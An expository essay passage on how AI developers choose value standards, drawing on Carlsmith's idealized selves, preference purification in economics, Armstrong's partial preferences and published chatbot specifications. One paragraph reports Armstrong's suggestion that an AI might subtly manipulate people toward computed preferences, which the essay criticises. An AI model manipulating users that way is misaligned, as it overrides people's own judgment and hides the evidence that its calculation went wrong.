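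Philosophers often recommend adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they agree, a method called reflective equilibrium. People can do this in different ways, depending on how much they value simple principles. Scientists have a reason to favor simplicity if simple theories are often true. Carlsmith asks why we should also favor simplicity in ethics if there is no independent ethical truth to discover.

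Full information would also require a very strange judge. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complex patterns. This self can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The larger self calls that a terrible mistake, and the actual Carlsmith can't tell whether that self has seen something precious or gone wrong.

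Another option is to use people's present views about how they should change. Nora might say she is willing to be moved by arguments but not by novels, and a program could collect many such statements. But people are often conflicted about this too. Nora may distrust novels in general and still be grateful for one that changed her at nineteen.

Even if someone's meta-preferences are clear, it isn't obvious that they should override the person's other preferences. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, and the data show only that she has both. Some people's views about how they should change would also serve them badly. They might settle their beliefs early and refuse to learn more, or agree to look at a pattern of pixels that reprograms whoever sees it. Saying that they would choose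 differently if they knew better already appeals to their corrected attitudes.

A rule based on corrected attitudes needs another rule for correcting them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect. If we required only that people approve of a procedure after going through it, we would have to allow Bob's conversion by conspiracy videos. We could add checks, such as having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while ten more approve each step. Carlsmith sees no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

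Carlsmith still finds idealized selves useful, as advisors he can trust to different degrees. A friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. He admits he hasn't worked out how such choices can be more than arbitrary.

This answer is about people choosing standards for themselves, and a developer who chooses a standard for millions of users is in a different position. Nora can decide whether to trust a novel, but if the developer's program quietly recommends it or hides it from her, the developer has made that decision for her.

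### Purified preferences in economics

Economists met a similar problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. Many treated the inconsistent choices as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

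One of their examples is a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. Some students said, for each of a range of amounts, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others received a mug first and said whether they would sell it for each amount. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or money. Yet the median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Such a large difference would be hard to defend, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Testing more students would only make the two figures more precise.

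In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The time of day they chose is not a good reason to eat something different a week later. But the experiment doesn't show whether they should have picked the Mars bar or an apple.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudging people toward better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this kind of approach pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology. Economists assume this agent is rational without trying to describe its psychology. It is hard to see how they could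 work out which snacks it would prefer, since someone with perfect attention and self-control might still like Mars bars.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies often sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. Calling this a mistake is reasonable because prices rank the options objectively. The television shoppers' stated requirements also provided an objective ranking, but there is none for apples and Mars bars.

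*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. The paper argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner agent. That may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine which price for the mug is right, because a student could consistently value it at either $3.12 or $7.12.

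*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and compares the axioms that economists use to infer people's welfare from their behavior. One such axiom is that a person's true preferences don't depend on context. Another is consumer sovereignty, which roughly means that people's choices have authority. If a student gave both prices for the mug, the first axiom would imply that at least one was wrong, while the second could accept both. An economist has to choose between these axioms before inferring anything about the student's welfare from the prices.

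### From facts to what ought to count

The philosopher David Hume observed that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Spizzirri (2026) applies this to AI training in *The Specification Trap*. A rater who picks one answer over another might be expressing a deep ethical commitment, following a whim, conforming to other people's views or misunderstanding the options. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioral data would show which it was.

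The example is less convincing than the principle, because more data can often distinguish a whim from a commitment, which tends to last longer. Hume's point applies once a program has identified a choice as a whim. To infer that the choice should count for less, the program needs another premise, which no record of choices supplies.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes three problems for developers: deciding what an AI system should aim at, finding out what people want and what the system's actions will lead to, and keeping up as the target changes. Data can help a great deal with finding out what people want and noticing when it changes. They can also inform the decision about what to aim at, but they can't settle it.

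Developers could assume that human values have a certain form and use data to fill in the details. In an *assistance game*, for example, an AI assumes that a person has a utility function, which scores every outcome, and learns about it by interacting with the person. Spizzirri replies that this still leaves a gap between facts and values, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, but Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

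Spizzirri objects to closing standards, not to choosing them. A closed standard no longer changes in response to the process it governs. Keeping a standard open is sensible, but somebody still has to judge the revisions, because a standard that changed whenever its users did would become egoistic when Nora did.

### How much has to be chosen

One reply to the whole argument is that all learning needs assumptions. To forecast tomorrow's weather from past weather, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past. We can't prove this from past records without assuming it again, but we don't conclude that forecasts are arbitrary.

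The comparison shows that needing an assumption is normal, and that some unproven assumptions are better than others. However, a forecaster with bad assumptions will eventually predict sunshine on a rainy day. If a program wrongly treats the novel as a source of insight, its predictions of what Nora does will still be correct, so no observation will reveal the error.

A more practical reply is that the standard can be thin. Most people would agree that a helper should correct plain factual errors, shouldn't lie, and should ask when in doubt. In easy cases, even quite different rules give the same answer:

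| Case | Replace only false beliefs | Follow what the person now wants to want | Follow what the person would approve of afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches for bleach, thinking it is water | Bring water | Bring water | Bring water |
| A smoker who knows the risks wishes to quit | Correct nothing | Help the smoker quit | Help the smoker quit, if the smoker would be glad later |
| A novel would turn Nora into an egoist, and she wants to stay generous | Leave her as she is | Leave her as she is | Either, because she would approve of whichever happened |

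Carlsmith expects some agreement even among very different idealized selves. He doubts that many of his own would want to spend their resources eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. A standard limited to such agreement still has to be chosen, but the choice is easy when hardly anyone objects. However, this standard covers the bleach case but gives little guidance about the smoker.

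Different corrections might also agree in hard cases if people carried them far enough. Nobody has shown this, and short corrections give little reason to expect it, since many people who read an argument about Allais's lotteries switched to the side it defended. One could still bet on agreement. If the procedures agree, a person gains by following them, and if they don't, the person loses nothing because every result is as good as any other. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this bet suits only people who don't yet know what they value. Nora already thinks her generosity is worth protecting, and the bet would put it at risk.

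A program could also remain uncertain between standards. Suppose it gives each of two standards a 50% chance of being right. Recommending the novel scores −10 by a standard that protects Nora's present values and +8 by one that favors wider experience. Not recommending it scores 0 by both. The expected score of recommending the novel is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 8 = −1, so the program doesn't recommend it.

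Normally a program would improve its odds by collecting evidence, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if the second is true)

Here the two standards make the same predictions about everything Nora will do and say, so the fraction is always 1 and the odds stay even however long the program watches her. The scale of the scores is also a choice. If the developers doubled the scores for wider experience, the expected score would be 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 16 = +3, and the program would recommend the novel. The program could treat the opinions of thoughtful people as evidence for one standard, but only by assuming that thoughtful people tend to be right about standards.

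Uncertainty is still useful because it leads the program to favor actions that do fairly well by both standards. The program could tell Nora that the novel exists and how it tends to affect readers, and let her decide.

### Proposed standards

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem about planners and rewards, has proposed stating the missing assumption openly. He starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in thought while holding other things fixed, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. He stipulates that these count as preferences and acknowledges that nothing in the universe compels this choice. A program would find them by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. It would weight each preference by its intensity, give less weight to those about extreme situations, and combine them into one utility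 function. For example, if someone wanted to date a particular person only to be happy and respected, the program would record a desire for happiness and respect. It would discourage the relationship if it predicted that neither would result.

In this scheme, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose Harriet's desire for her co-worker to fail has a weight of 6 and her desire for a friendly office has a weight of 5. If her wish to be less spiteful halves the first weight, her desire for a friendly office outweighs it by 5 to 3. A weaker wish would lower it less, so meta-preferences have some influence without automatically overriding other preferences. But somebody has to decide how much influence they have and which questions are short enough to ask. The limit on length would probably rule out asking Nora what she would want after reading a whole novel.

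People might not accept the result. Armstrong suggests that if developers were confident that the combined preferences were fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people toward those preferences, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they truly want. This is worrying because a person's objection could be the best evidence that the calculation had gone wrong.

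In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for how an assistant should behave instead of a formula for what a person wants. They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily trade time against comfort. They also think informed preferences help when a person's wants change through learning or reasoning, but they consider this only a partial solution. People also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, and in those cases the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones.

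Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training a general-purpose assistant to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values, recognizes that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision, and stays neutral about which option is best. They point out that much of RLHF already trains assistants in roughly this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like to receive it, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants.

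This works well for the violinist deciding whether to have a child. The assistant can tell her what parents and touring musicians report without working out which life her informed self would choose. It works less well for Nora. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to allow "normatively acceptable" ways of changing one's values and to avoid manipulation, so a developer would have to know which kind of change the novel causes. They propose that everyone affected should negotiate such standards. In reply to a similar proposal, Großmann argues that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

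Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of values, which they call thick models. They compare these to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what it expresses. They describe four ways to set such limits:

- Developers can restrict what a value may be about, for example by counting only things that are part of living well and excluding those that are merely means, such as acquiring wealth.
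- They can require a connection to real life, such as a moral situation the person has faced.
- They can test whether something remains good across many situations, as honesty tends to.
- They can require each new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an error or covering something the old one left out.

The requirement that a change be an improvement comes closest to separating insight from mind-hacking. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each matters. Nora's change would have to pass a similar test. If the novel showed her that she had been neglecting her own life, egoism might correct that, but so might giving a little less to charity. People could still disagree about whether she had neglected anything. The proposed grammar isn't entirely neutral about content either, since someone might want wealth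 for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a fixed minimum. An AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the law. It shouldn't break these limits even to get good results. For example, it shouldn't exaggerate how well a treatment works, even though this may persuade a patient to keep taking it. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

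Kazeev and Phan reply to the objection that this minimum is culturally biased by arguing that each part has an external test. Accuracy is tested against reality, competence against outcomes, and honesty by whether the AI's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. They concede that preferring external tests is also a choice rooted in a tradition. They also argue that coherent extrapolated volition presupposes accuracy and competence, because it is defined by what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster".

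The minimum would prevent many bad corrections, including any that relied on lies. But Kazeev and Phan say its objectivity is "of means, not of ends". They take the goal from the user and treat the choice among contested goals as a legitimate matter of values. An honest, accurate and lawful AI could either recommend the novel to Nora or advise her against it.

### What developers have written down

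Chatbot developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, and some have published the standards they use. In the constitution it released for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the deeper goals behind a request and the person's long-term wellbeing. Anthropic treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, unless they want to improve as a programmer. Anthropic also warns against paternalism, and tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life.

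OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asked its models to address the intent behind instructions without overstepping, and never to steer users in pursuit of a model's own agenda.

Anthropic's test is a modest version of a full-information account. It doesn't specify how long the person reflects or what they learn first, so Claude has to judge both in each conversation. For the request about code, almost any amount of reflection would probably give the same answer. For a lonely person who talks to Claude every evening, a week of reflection might give a different answer than an hour would.

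Edelman and colleagues criticize standards written in ordinary text, such as the Model Spec and Anthropic's earlier constitutional method. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas, and each is helpful in some sense. Courts face similar ambiguities, but they have precedents and procedures for interpreting the law. This criticism predates Anthropic's 2026 document, which gives reasons for many of its instructions. Reasons help with unforeseen cases, but someone still has to weigh them against one another.

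Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much freedom such principles leave to whoever applies them. They used 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public, and two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favored an answer favored the same one, or no principle favored either answer.

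When the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters still picked the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too harsh. The raters weren't told to follow these principles, so some may have had good reasons that the principles didn't cover. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer the principles favored. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but it was compared with its own judgments.

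The conflicts show how raters rank the principles. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to principles instead of answers.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer is more accurate, and another does more to reduce their anxiety. If raters favor reducing anxiety in 73% of such conflicts, it gets a weight 1 higher than accuracy. Reward models trained on the raters' choices could learn a similar ranking, but chatbots trained with those reward models didn't reliably learn it.

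This method can reveal a standard that raters apply but have never written down. A developer who discovers that raters put reassurance above accuracy still has to decide whether the chatbot should do the same.
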